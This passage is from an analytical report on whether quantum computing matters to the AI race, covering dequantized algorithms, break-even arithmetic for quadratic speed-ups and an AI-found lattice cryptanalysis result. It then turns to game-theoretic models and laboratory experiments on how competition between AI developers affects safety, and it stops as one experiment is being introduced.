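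Several promising quantum algorithms for machine learning have also lost their advantage over ordinary ones. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that recommends products based on customers' preferences. It appeared to be exponentially faster than any ordinary algorithm. In 2018 Ewin Tang, a student at the University of Texas, tried to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it, but instead found one that nearly did.

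Tang noticed that Kerenidis and Prakash had assumed the data was already in a form a quantum computer could load quickly. The same form lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, favoring larger ones. If customers' tastes follow a few broad patterns, a small sample picked this way is enough to make good recommendations. Tang and others then found similar replacements for quantum algorithms that group data or find its main patterns.

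These replacements are often too slow for practical use, and they don't work for every problem. But they removed the main evidence for an exponential speed-up in those areas. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) uses recommendation systems as the first example in its discussion of whether anyone can predict a quantum advantage. If a company had invested in quantum computers to improve its recommendations, a single paper would have removed much of its reason for doing so.

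### How slow operations use up a quadratic speed-up

For many tasks in search, optimisation and machine learning, the best quantum algorithms offer a quadratic speed-up, so a quantum computer might need a million steps where an ordinary computer needs a trillion. But each quantum step takes far longer, so the quantum computer is faster overall only if the problem is large enough. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) worked out how large in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*. They work for Google, so they too had little reason to be pessimistic.

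Suppose that the quantum computer needs M steps, each lasting t_Q seconds, and the ordinary computer needs M² steps, each lasting t_C seconds:

quantum time = M × t_Q

ordinary time = M² × t_C

The two are equal when M = t_Q / t_C, and at that point both computers take t_Q² / t_C seconds. Babbush and colleagues estimated that one of the error-corrected operations used for ordinary logic would take 170 microseconds. An ordinary processor completes a cycle in about 0.33 nanoseconds. If each step consists of 100 such operations, the calculation goes like this:

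1. A quantum step takes 100 × 170 microseconds, or 17 milliseconds.
2. An ordinary step takes 100 × 0.33 nanoseconds, or 33 nanoseconds.
3. The quantum computer draws level after 0.017 ÷ 0.000000033, or about 515,000 steps.
4. That takes 515,000 × 17 milliseconds, or about 2.4 hours.

A problem that takes less than 2.4 hours should therefore stay on the ordinary computer. This result still unfairly favors the quantum computer, because it assumes the ordinary computer uses a single processor core. Such work usually divides easily among cores, and an error-corrected quantum computer would probably need thousands of them just to process its error checks. If 3,000 cores share the problem, the break-even time is 3,000 times as long, or about ten months.

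| Task | Speed-up | Break-even against 1 core | Break-even against 3,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 operations per step | Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 10 months |
| Simulated annealing | Quadratic | 320 days | 2,600 years |
| 100 operations per step | Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 20 seconds |

Simulated annealing, the trial-and-error method that also appears in the dispute over chip layouts, is a more realistic example. Babbush and colleagues based their figures for its quantum step on a detailed design and those for its ordinary step on an efficient program. The 3,000-core figure in that row comes from simply multiplying their result.

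The break-even time depends on the square of t_Q, so operations ten times as fast would cut ten months to three days. The break-even time for simulated annealing would still be 26 years. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) found a more efficient design for a problem in finance and was less pessimistic, but reached the same general conclusion. A quartic speed-up, where the ordinary computer needs M⁴ steps, would be much more promising, but few useful tasks are known to offer one.

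### The best case for a benefit to AI

Chemistry avoids most of these problems. A molecule's description is short and therefore easy to load, and quantum computers are expected to simulate some molecules exponentially faster than ordinary computers. AI models that predict the properties of molecules learn mostly from approximate calculations. A quantum computer could supply accurate examples where the approximations fail, and a model trained on them could predict the properties of similar molecules in seconds.

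There would be few examples at first. A simulation with a billion operations would take about two days at 170 microseconds each, so one machine would need more than 50 years to produce 10,000 examples. At a trillion operations, a single example would take over five years. Later machines may be faster or do many operations at once, and a few accurate examples could be enough to correct a model trained on data that is easier to produce. Even so, the benefit would go mainly to scientific models. Language models would gain only indirectly, for instance if the chemistry led to better materials for chips.

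Supporters also point to sampling, since a chatbot chooses each word at random from a list of probabilities and quantum computers can sample from some distributions that ordinary computers can't. *The vast world of quantum advantage* describes a related task, cooling a quantum system until it settles, which is easy for a quantum computer but hard for an ordinary one unless ordinary computers can efficiently do everything that quantum computers can. This is good evidence of an advantage in physics. There is no comparable evidence that sampling from the patterns in text or pictures is hard for ordinary computers, and existing models already do it with little computing power.

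Training an AI model is a form of optimisation, so a large quantum speed-up in optimisation would affect AI most directly. In 2025 Google researchers published a method called decoded quantum interferometry, which appears to give much more than a quadratic speed-up on certain optimisation problems. But those problems have a neat algebraic structure that nobody has found in neural network training. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage*, written in June 2025, predicted credible evidence of some quantum advantage within two years, but that advantage might have nothing to do with AI.

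### How AI helps quantum computers

AI has already helped quantum research. Each cycle of error correction produces warning signals, and a program called a decoder infers which errors probably caused them. In 2024 Google DeepMind and Google's quantum team presented AlphaQubit, a decoder that uses a Transformer. They trained it first on simulated errors and then on signals from a real chip.

Willow's factor of 2.14 depended on this type of neural network. With the best conventional decoder, the factor was 2.04, and the largest code made about 20 percent more errors. The gap would widen with larger codes, and at distance 27 the neural network would leave about half as many errors if both factors held. But the network took 24 microseconds to decode each cycle, and Willow's cycles last 1.1 microseconds, so the researchers could use it only after the experiment had ended. AlphaQubit 2, which DeepMind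 presented in December 2025, takes less than a microsecond per cycle on commercial AI accelerators for codes up to distance 11.

Google had an advantage here because it owned the quantum chip, the AI laboratory and many accelerators. It shared some of that advantage by publishing Willow's data, which other researchers can use to train their own decoders. AI helped quantum computing rather than the reverse, much as Genie and Gemini helped Waymo.

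### A quantum algorithm from an Anthropic model

Anthropic has no known programme to build quantum computers, but on 30 November 2026 it published a new quantum algorithm. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) attributes the algorithm to unreleased Claude models. The algorithm attacks lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids of points with hundreds of dimensions. Standards bodies chose this method because they expected it to resist quantum computers. Some of the grids are "structured", meaning they follow an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient, and the new algorithm exploits that pattern.

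Cryptographers had assumed that the computation needed for an attack would grow exponentially with n, the size of each structured part. With the new algorithm, it grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to n^(log n) when the number of parts is fixed. Ignoring all constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the computation by 2²⁵⁶ if it grew as 2ⁿ, but by only 2¹⁷ if it grew as n^(log₂ n).

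This doesn't break the encryption people use. The constants are so large that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the two main US standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers. Those standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, which rapidly increases the computation the attack needs. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will ever make it practical.

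The result may be more important for quantum computing than for security. Before he had seen the paper, the quantum theorist Scott Aaronson called the result "a huge development in cryptanalysis" in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) and reasoned that it must be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally. In an update after the paper came out, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he added that much depends on whether somebody can reduce the overhead of having more parts.

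Quantum theory is public, and a strong model can work on it using ordinary chips, so a developer can contribute without having spent ten years on quantum hardware. But building a quantum computer takes specialised factories, refrigerators and years of experiments. If AI finds more uses for quantum computers, companies such as Google and IBM may gain the most, because they are closest to having machines that could run the new algorithms.

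### Codebreaking, state contracts and the value of an option

Quantum computers could still affect the AI race through codebreaking. A large one could break RSA, a widely used encryption method, with an algorithm Peter Shor discovered in 1994. Google's Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that this would take less than a week and fewer than a million physical qubits, while the company's Willow chip has 105. The algorithm is well established, but it is conjecture that using it would decide an AI race. A company could not legally read its rivals' messages, although a government might use such a machine to steal foreign models or research.

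AI may also break encryption before quantum computers do, since models at Anthropic and OpenAI have already found flaws, unrelated to the lattice work, in cryptography now in use. Both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by mid-2027, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). As others do the same, there will be less for a future quantum computer to decrypt, apart from old messages that somebody has recorded.

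The US National Security Agency (NSA) is considering security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive cryptography and wants to see important findings first, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, and one said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. Of the three, only Google has a large quantum programme, so the NSA is evidently concerned about the AI models themselves.

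Governments also pay for quantum research directly. The US defence research agency DARPA is testing whether any company's quantum computer design can become useful by 2033, and offers up to about $300 million to those that reach the last stage. That is a lot for a start-up, but Alphabet's capital expenditure averaged that much every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. These contracts are too small to pay for a frontier AI model. They might bring a company closer to officials who decide on power supplies, export rules or defence work, but there is no good evidence that this has helped anyone's AI business.

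A quantum programme may also be worth having as an option, a fairly cheap way to keep open the chance of a much larger investment later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme costs $5 billion over ten years and has a 5 percent chance of becoming important to AI. If a latecomer could then catch up by spending $20 billion, the programme's expected saving would be 5 percent of that, or $1 billion, which is too little to justify the cost for AI alone. If nobody could catch up in time and the lead were worth $200 billion, the expected gain would be $10 billion, twice the programme's cost.

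The probability and the value of the lead in this example are both guesses, but there is better evidence about how easily a latecomer could catch up. IBM and Amazon already rent out quantum computers over the internet, and Google bought Atlantic Quantum in 2025. As long as an AI developer can still rent machines and buy start-ups, it can reasonably wait. Waiting would be riskier if a rival owned the first useful machine and kept it for itself, as Google did with its early TPUs.

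## Formal models of races between unequal developers

Researchers use formal models to study how a company would have behaved if its compute had cost more or its rivals had been further behind. Contracts and case histories can't show this because they only record what companies did with their chips. A model describes each company with a few numbers, such as its ability and how much it dislikes losing, and assumes that each company makes the best choice for itself given what the others choose. The race is in a Nash equilibrium when no company could do better by changing only its own choice, and researchers can calculate how much risk the companies take at that point. When models give different results, it is usually because they make different assumptions about AI.

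### Why a leader's safety depends on its lead

Most later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the model describes them with three numbers:

- Capability, c, is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions.
- Safety, s, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works properly instead of causing a disaster.
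- Enmity, e, is how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.5, for the following reasons:

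1. To overtake, the runner-up must take at least 0.3 less safety than the leader, which means just under 0.2. Its expected payoff from winning that way is about 0.2.
2. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets 0.4 when the leader's AI is safe, which happens half the time. Its expected payoff is again 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking.
3. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from overtaking and 0.24 from accepting defeat. It would overtake, so the leader can't afford to be that careful.

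In general, with Δ for the leader's advantage in capability:

leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

This is the simplest version of the argument that a developer with a large lead can be cautious. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity would make the leader completely safe. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions at all. This result is hard to believe of real companies, and it follows from the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race.

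Extra teams raise the danger because they bring the leading teams closer together in capability. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, so the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ / (n + 1). With μ and enmity both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Extra teams do not raise the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

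### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster is then 50 percent instead of 67 percent. A team that learns that a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions, so Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information could be dangerous. If that held generally, published estimates of how many chips each developer uses would make the race a little riskier.

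*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) corrects this conclusion with a model of states competing over a dangerous military technology. When capabilities become public, close rivals race harder, but rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that public information is worse than private information only when the race is highly decisive, and that disclosure makes everybody safer in other races. The danger also grows if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each side then relies partly on the other's caution.

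Competition between today's AI models doesn't look very decisive. OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index about a week after Epoch AI announced it, and most customers can switch developers at short notice. That favours disclosure for now. A lead could become much more decisive if AI took over most AI research, since the leader's models would then help it pull further ahead.

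### When cheaper compute lowers safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a price for compute, which neither of those models includes. This makes its model the most useful for judging investment in chips, because a company with its own chips is in much the same position as one that pays less for compute.

Each developer in the model buys compute and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Two production functions turn the compute into results:

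p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the developer's AI and s is its odds of not causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β, which economists call elasticities, measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. The trade-off θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

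A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster harms every developer. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses.

Now suppose that cheaper chips let a developer multiply both kinds of compute by k. Its odds of safety are then multiplied by:

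k^(α − θβ)

When α and β are both 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. For this case, the table shows what happens when all compute doubles and each of two identical developers starts with a 90 percent chance of being safe.

| Trade-off θ | Change in each developer's odds of safety | Each developer's chance of being safe | Chance that both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
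| 0.5 | Up 19% | 91.5% | 83.6% |
| 1 | None | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| 2 | Down 29% | 86.4% | 74.7% |

The developers don't have to keep dividing their compute in the same way. With θ at 2, a developer that doubled its performance compute could hold its odds steady by quadrupling its safety compute. But competition discourages this, because compute spent on safety does nothing to win the race. Jensen and colleagues calculated what identical developers would choose and found that cheaper compute lowers safety whenever

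θ > α / β

and raises it when θ is below that ratio. In the example the ratio is 1. They checked the rule by solving the model for many combinations of numbers and didn't prove it mathematically.

The trade-off may be small, or even negative, where customers insist on safety. Jensen and colleagues note that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed. They also cite an experiment in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained only to be helpful. This suggests that the trade-off was mild for the chatbots of 2022. It may be different for a model that can find flaws in cryptography, because the same skill makes the model more valuable and more dangerous.

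### How large an advantage has to be

In this model, a company whose chips are far cheaper than everyone else's can be the safest outcome, even though competition authorities might worry about it most. If one developer's price falls close to zero while its rivals' prices stay the same, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent. The rivals can no longer compete seriously, so the favoured developer has enough cheap compute both to win and to be careful.

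A smaller discount can instead reduce safety. The favoured developer uses part of it to raise performance, which makes its system harder to keep safe when the trade-off between performance and safety is steep. Its rivals are still close enough to win, so they cut safety to keep up. As the discount grows, safety first falls and later recovers.

Google's advantage seems to belong in the smaller category. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that Google gets about 1.6 times as much peak speed per dollar from its own Ironwood chip as from Nvidia's, so it pays about 38 percent less per unit of compute. Jensen and colleagues used a 50 percent discount in several examples and described it as "not extremely large". When the trade-off in those examples was very steep, safety was highest if nobody got a discount.

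If the trade-off is steep, the discount does less harm when it goes to the developer that is better at turning compute into performance, because it relieves pressure on the likely winner instead of making the race closer. Google DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its models trailed OpenAI's the following autumn. If that gap reflects a real difference in productivity, Google's chips are helping the less productive developer, which is the more harmful case in this model.

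Helping the more careful developer doesn't always make a race safer. Jensen and colleagues found that it did when only the winner could cause a disaster and one developer thought safety was much harder to achieve than its rival did. But when developers differed in how bad they thought a disaster would be, it was often safer to help the less careful one, because a careless developer that falls behind cuts its precautions more sharply than a careful one does.

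There is also reason to doubt that even a huge lead would make a company careful. In the model, a developer wants performance only to beat its rivals. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold if developers value having better AI sooner for its own sake, as a company with customers plainly does. Anthropic's compute bills, for example, would be just as large if it had no close rival.

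The leader's caution may not be enough to keep the race safe if the companies trailing it are desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between bitter enemies, however, a wider gap can increase the danger. Commercial rivals are usually less hostile than that, but governments that see AI as decisive for national security may not be.

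### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a critical period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between serving customers and capability research, which produces stronger models.

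Arriving later gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month the value of a month, V. With N developers, each accepts another month of delay only if:

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

In this condition, r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for getting money sooner. The winner's prize makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a developer's odds of winning it. For three developers, the right-hand side comes to about 8.3 percent a month:

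- 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience.
- 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the industry.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

A rule setting the same research share for everybody would remove the last two. Nobody could gain on a rival by hurrying, and the industry would take the full danger into account, so a delay would be worthwhile whenever V exceeded 0.25 percent.

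| Developers | Compute for capability research | Length of the critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three, under a common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

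When there are more developers, each races harder because it has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the total danger. This assumes that an extra developer doesn't add danger simply by existing. If it does, each developer may put less compute into research, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

The 69-month figure depends on developers giving up almost all capability research for nearly six years. That would be easier in the model than in reality, because the model's payoffs leave out revenue from customers during that time. The 30-month version is closer to what companies might accept, but it leaves a much higher risk.

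Restraint by one developer lowers the chance of catastrophe less than a common rule for all three would. If one developer cut its research to 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That drop is only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring.

Sharing research would slow the race if every developer published its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's work would move everyone closer to the same danger, so they would all choose the pace of the common rule. Gan accepts that delays, secrets and foreign competitors would weaken this effect. Google's publication of the Transformer was different because it gave rivals one important idea, and they could then race by making private improvements.

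### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. The accord asks each company to:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- have an internal team check that those controls work
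- appoint an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though according to its text some of the steps might later become law. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. But if every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The developers would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

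Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how audits work in the model, where they can affect safety research but take no time. In practice, an auditor's concerns could delay a release by weeks or months, which would slow a company even without a formal limit. But the accord doesn't oblige companies to wait, and a company that expects its rivals to release on schedule has a strong reason not to.

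### Slowing down when a rival can respond

Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, whereas real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

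The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of the companies' top speed:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
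- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example with λ = 0.9, a company with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up. Both would be better off if the rival then slowed down too. But if the rival always raced, the leader would earn 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing immediately. This difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going, so the companies' expectations of each other can matter more than their chips.

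In this model, a lead over a rival can make a developer more cautious only if the developer is not too far ahead of safety knowledge. A leader slightly ahead of that knowledge may pause and let its rival catch up. A leader far ahead of it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to danger for a long time.

Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their best models, because the longer a model stays secret, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reached a similar result for companies that can't restart once they stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Learning this sooner doesn't always help in that model, because it can also tempt each company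 to wait for the other to stop first. A company that designs chips for its own use may be harder to monitor than one that rents them, since outsiders can't work out its computing power from a supplier's contracts.

Other models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, reports that in this model a company's credible commitment to go slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals don't respond to small cuts by one developer under the main set of numbers, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller. The size of the prize therefore matters to the disagreement about unilateral pledges, and nobody knows how large it will be.

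Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that companies in a crowded field may race even when they expect building very advanced AI to do them more harm than good. If a rival's disaster would ruin a company anyway, the company may as well try to win. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also delay AI, because a company may hold back its product to learn from a rival's mistakes. But a strong advantage from being first leads companies to release too early.

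### Chips kept in-house

If Google kept all its TPUs for itself, the effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues would depend on where Google started. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and Google is 0.1 behind a single rival, whose safety level is therefore 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. If cheaper chips raised Google's capability by 0.1, the two would be level and neither would take any precautions. If the chips raised it by 0.3, Google would lead by 0.2 and choose a safety level of 0.4. An advantage is therefore dangerous if it only closes the gap, but not if it opens a new one. The model of Jensen and colleagues gives the same pattern when the trade-off is steep, even though winning in that model depends partly on luck.

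Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the advantage. If one of the three developers has 1.6 times as much compute as each of the others, and all three keep putting half of their compute into research, the favoured developer works about 26 percent faster at any given stage, because research speed rises with the square root of compute. It finishes in about 15.5 months instead of 18. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so its chance of winning rises from 33 to 38 percent. That increase could be worth a great deal of money, but the other two would still have excellent reasons to race.

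In-house chips would make the race safer if they kept a developer out of it. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. But as long as other suppliers have chips, Google's refusal to sell its own would probably make its rivals' compute more expensive without forcing any of them out.

### Chips sold to rivals

In these models, selling chips makes a race more dangerous if it brings the leaders closer together or adds another serious competitor. Google's largest known TPU customer, Anthropic, was already at the frontier and had other suppliers, so the sales may not have added a competitor. They also didn't help a laggard catch up with Google, because Anthropic's best model already outscored Google's in autumn 2026. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the gap that matters is between the two best developers, and by November those were Anthropic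 and OpenAI, which were almost level. Selling more TPUs to Anthropic alone would widen that gap and make the race safer, but selling them to OpenAI as well could close it again.

Google also profits when its customers succeed, which could reduce its enmity towards them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses a related arrangement in which developers promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad for a developer. If the winner gave away half the prize and every developer valued the donations as highly as winning, enmity would halve and the same lead would support twice as much safety.

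Google's stake in Anthropic is a smaller version of this. If Google were the runner-up to Anthropic, a 15 percent share of Anthropic's winnings would reduce the enmity from 1 to 0.85. A lead of 0.4 would then support a safety level of 0.47 instead of 0.4. If selling chips to Anthropic had somehow reduced Anthropic's lead by more than 15 percent, the race would still be more dangerous overall. Anthropic owns no comparable share of Google, so it would have no similar reason to hold back if Google were ahead.

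The models' predictions differ most when chips become cheaper for every developer. Google's TPU programme may already have had this effect by giving Nvidia's customers an alternative. If cheaper chips raised every team's capability by the same amount, *Racing to the Precipice* implies no change in safety, because the gaps between teams would stay the same. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the result depends on whether θ is above or below α / β. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. They can make AI safer when there are few companies, because each has more to spend on precautions, but they make it more dangerous when there are many.

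All three models could be right, each for a different situation. With about five leading developers, the last model would be the easiest to apply, but no one knows how many companies make a race crowded.

### Judgments behind the numbers

Researchers have repeatedly shown that neural network performance improves with compute in a regular way, which supports the performance function of Jensen and colleagues. There is much less evidence for their safety function, and nobody has measured θ for a frontier model. Enmity has no natural unit. Researchers could ask executives how much they would mind losing, but the executives would have reasons not to answer honestly.

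Gan took four important inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three developers, an 18-month critical period, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40 percent chance under strict regulation. The number of developers roughly matches the industry, but the other three inputs are judgments. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months is a result. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same scenario, describes the numbers as "built from risk judgments".

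If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it were below about 12 percent, no value of κ would produce the assumed race, because impatience and the shared danger would already push developers past the 50 percent research share. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate is 5 to 10 percent. They weren't asked about development at full speed, which should be riskier, but many would probably still give an estimate too low for the main calculation to work.

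The model with compute prices also doesn't cover Google's position. Jensen and colleagues assume that whoever sets the price is outside the race and wants the race to be safe, but Google competes with its own chip customers. It may raise prices to protect its models or cut them to win orders, and safety is unlikely to be the main reason for either.

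## Laboratory experiments on races and head starts

The formal models assume that each developer works out its best move. Experimenters instead pay volunteers to play a small race and record what they do. A computer can choose at random who starts ahead, so experimenters can attribute differences in behavior between leaders and laggards to the head start.

### Students who started level or behind

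For *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) recruited mostly students in Zurich. In one experiment, 86 people played in pairs as rival companies. A player chose n, the percentage chance of moving up one level of technology, and paid for it in points:

cost = 600 × (n / 100)²

A 20 percent chance of success cost 24 points and a 40 percent chance cost 96. In each round, the player ahead earned 200 points and the player behind earned nothing. Tied players earned 100 points each without competition and nothing under full competition, as if a price war had wiped out their profits. The player behind also got 30 percentage points added to their chance of success for free, because copying is easier than inventing.

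Each player stated how much they would invest if they started level or one step behind, and the computer then picked their position. The averages below are calculated from the differences that Aghion and colleagues report. After each round, long games had a 10 percent chance of ending and short games an 80 percent chance.

| Starting position | Game | Average n, no competition | Average n, full competition |
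|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Long | 28 | 38 |
| Level | Short | 21 | 27 |
| One step behind | Long | 30 | 24 |
| One step behind | Short | 26 | 15 |

Competition made tied players invest more, because only a lead earned them anything. It made players who were behind invest less, because catching up alone no longer earned them anything. But they didn't give up, and they cut back less in long games, where catching up could be a step towards a later lead.

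Being behind discouraged players from investing mainly when rivals who were level with each other earned nothing. In long games, it lowered investment from 38 to 24 under full competition and made almost no difference without competition. If AI developers with equally good models end up undercutting each other's prices, a head start should discourage the laggard more. This experiment can't show whether leaders relax, because a player who was ahead had to wait for the other to catch up before investing again.

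In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds, took turns to invest and could extend a lead. The best technology in each pair reached level 11.7 on average without competition and 13.5 under full competition, so competition sped up progress by about 15 percent. Under competition, the share of time that rivals were tied also fell by about 10 percentage points. Aghion and colleagues also cite a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds in which adding contestants lowered each player's investment but raised the total. A field with fewer developers could therefore progress more slowly even if each developer invested more.

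### Patent races

In a patent race, players invest in stages and the first to reach the end wins a prize. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known theory of such races and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The race also did not become a near-monopoly as the gap widened, so falling behind discouraged players less than the theory implied.

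*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with a series of prizes and no fixed end. In most versions, one player became entrenched in the lead. In theory, small changes to the rules should have determined whether competition lasted, but players reacted to them far less than predicted. A 2008 version of the paper also reports that investment was highest when rivals were close. Leads may have lasted longer than in Zizzo's earlier races because a leader could go on to win the next prize. AI developers are in a similar position because they release new models every few months.

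*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that leaders relax. The experiment had eight sessions of ten races each and varied who started ahead. In each round a player chose no effort, low effort or high effort, and high effort cost more than three times as much as low. Players who were level tried hardest, leaders tried less, and followers tried least. Those who started ahead also won more often.

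In theory, a follower two or more points behind should stop investing, and the leader should then drop to low effort. Real players still wasted money in unequal races, where the theory predicts no waste, so some probably kept investing when they should have stopped. Kassab and Xie also included spillovers, in which each player gained an extra point of knowledge from the other if both invested. After receiving a spillover, players invested more in the next round, which fits the argument that companies do research partly so they can learn from their rivals.

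Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped as they neared the finish. Developers that agree to slow down could face the same problem, because the temptation to break the agreement would be greatest just before somebody won.

### An AI race with a safety choice

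None of those players could gain speed by taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added that choice. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other:

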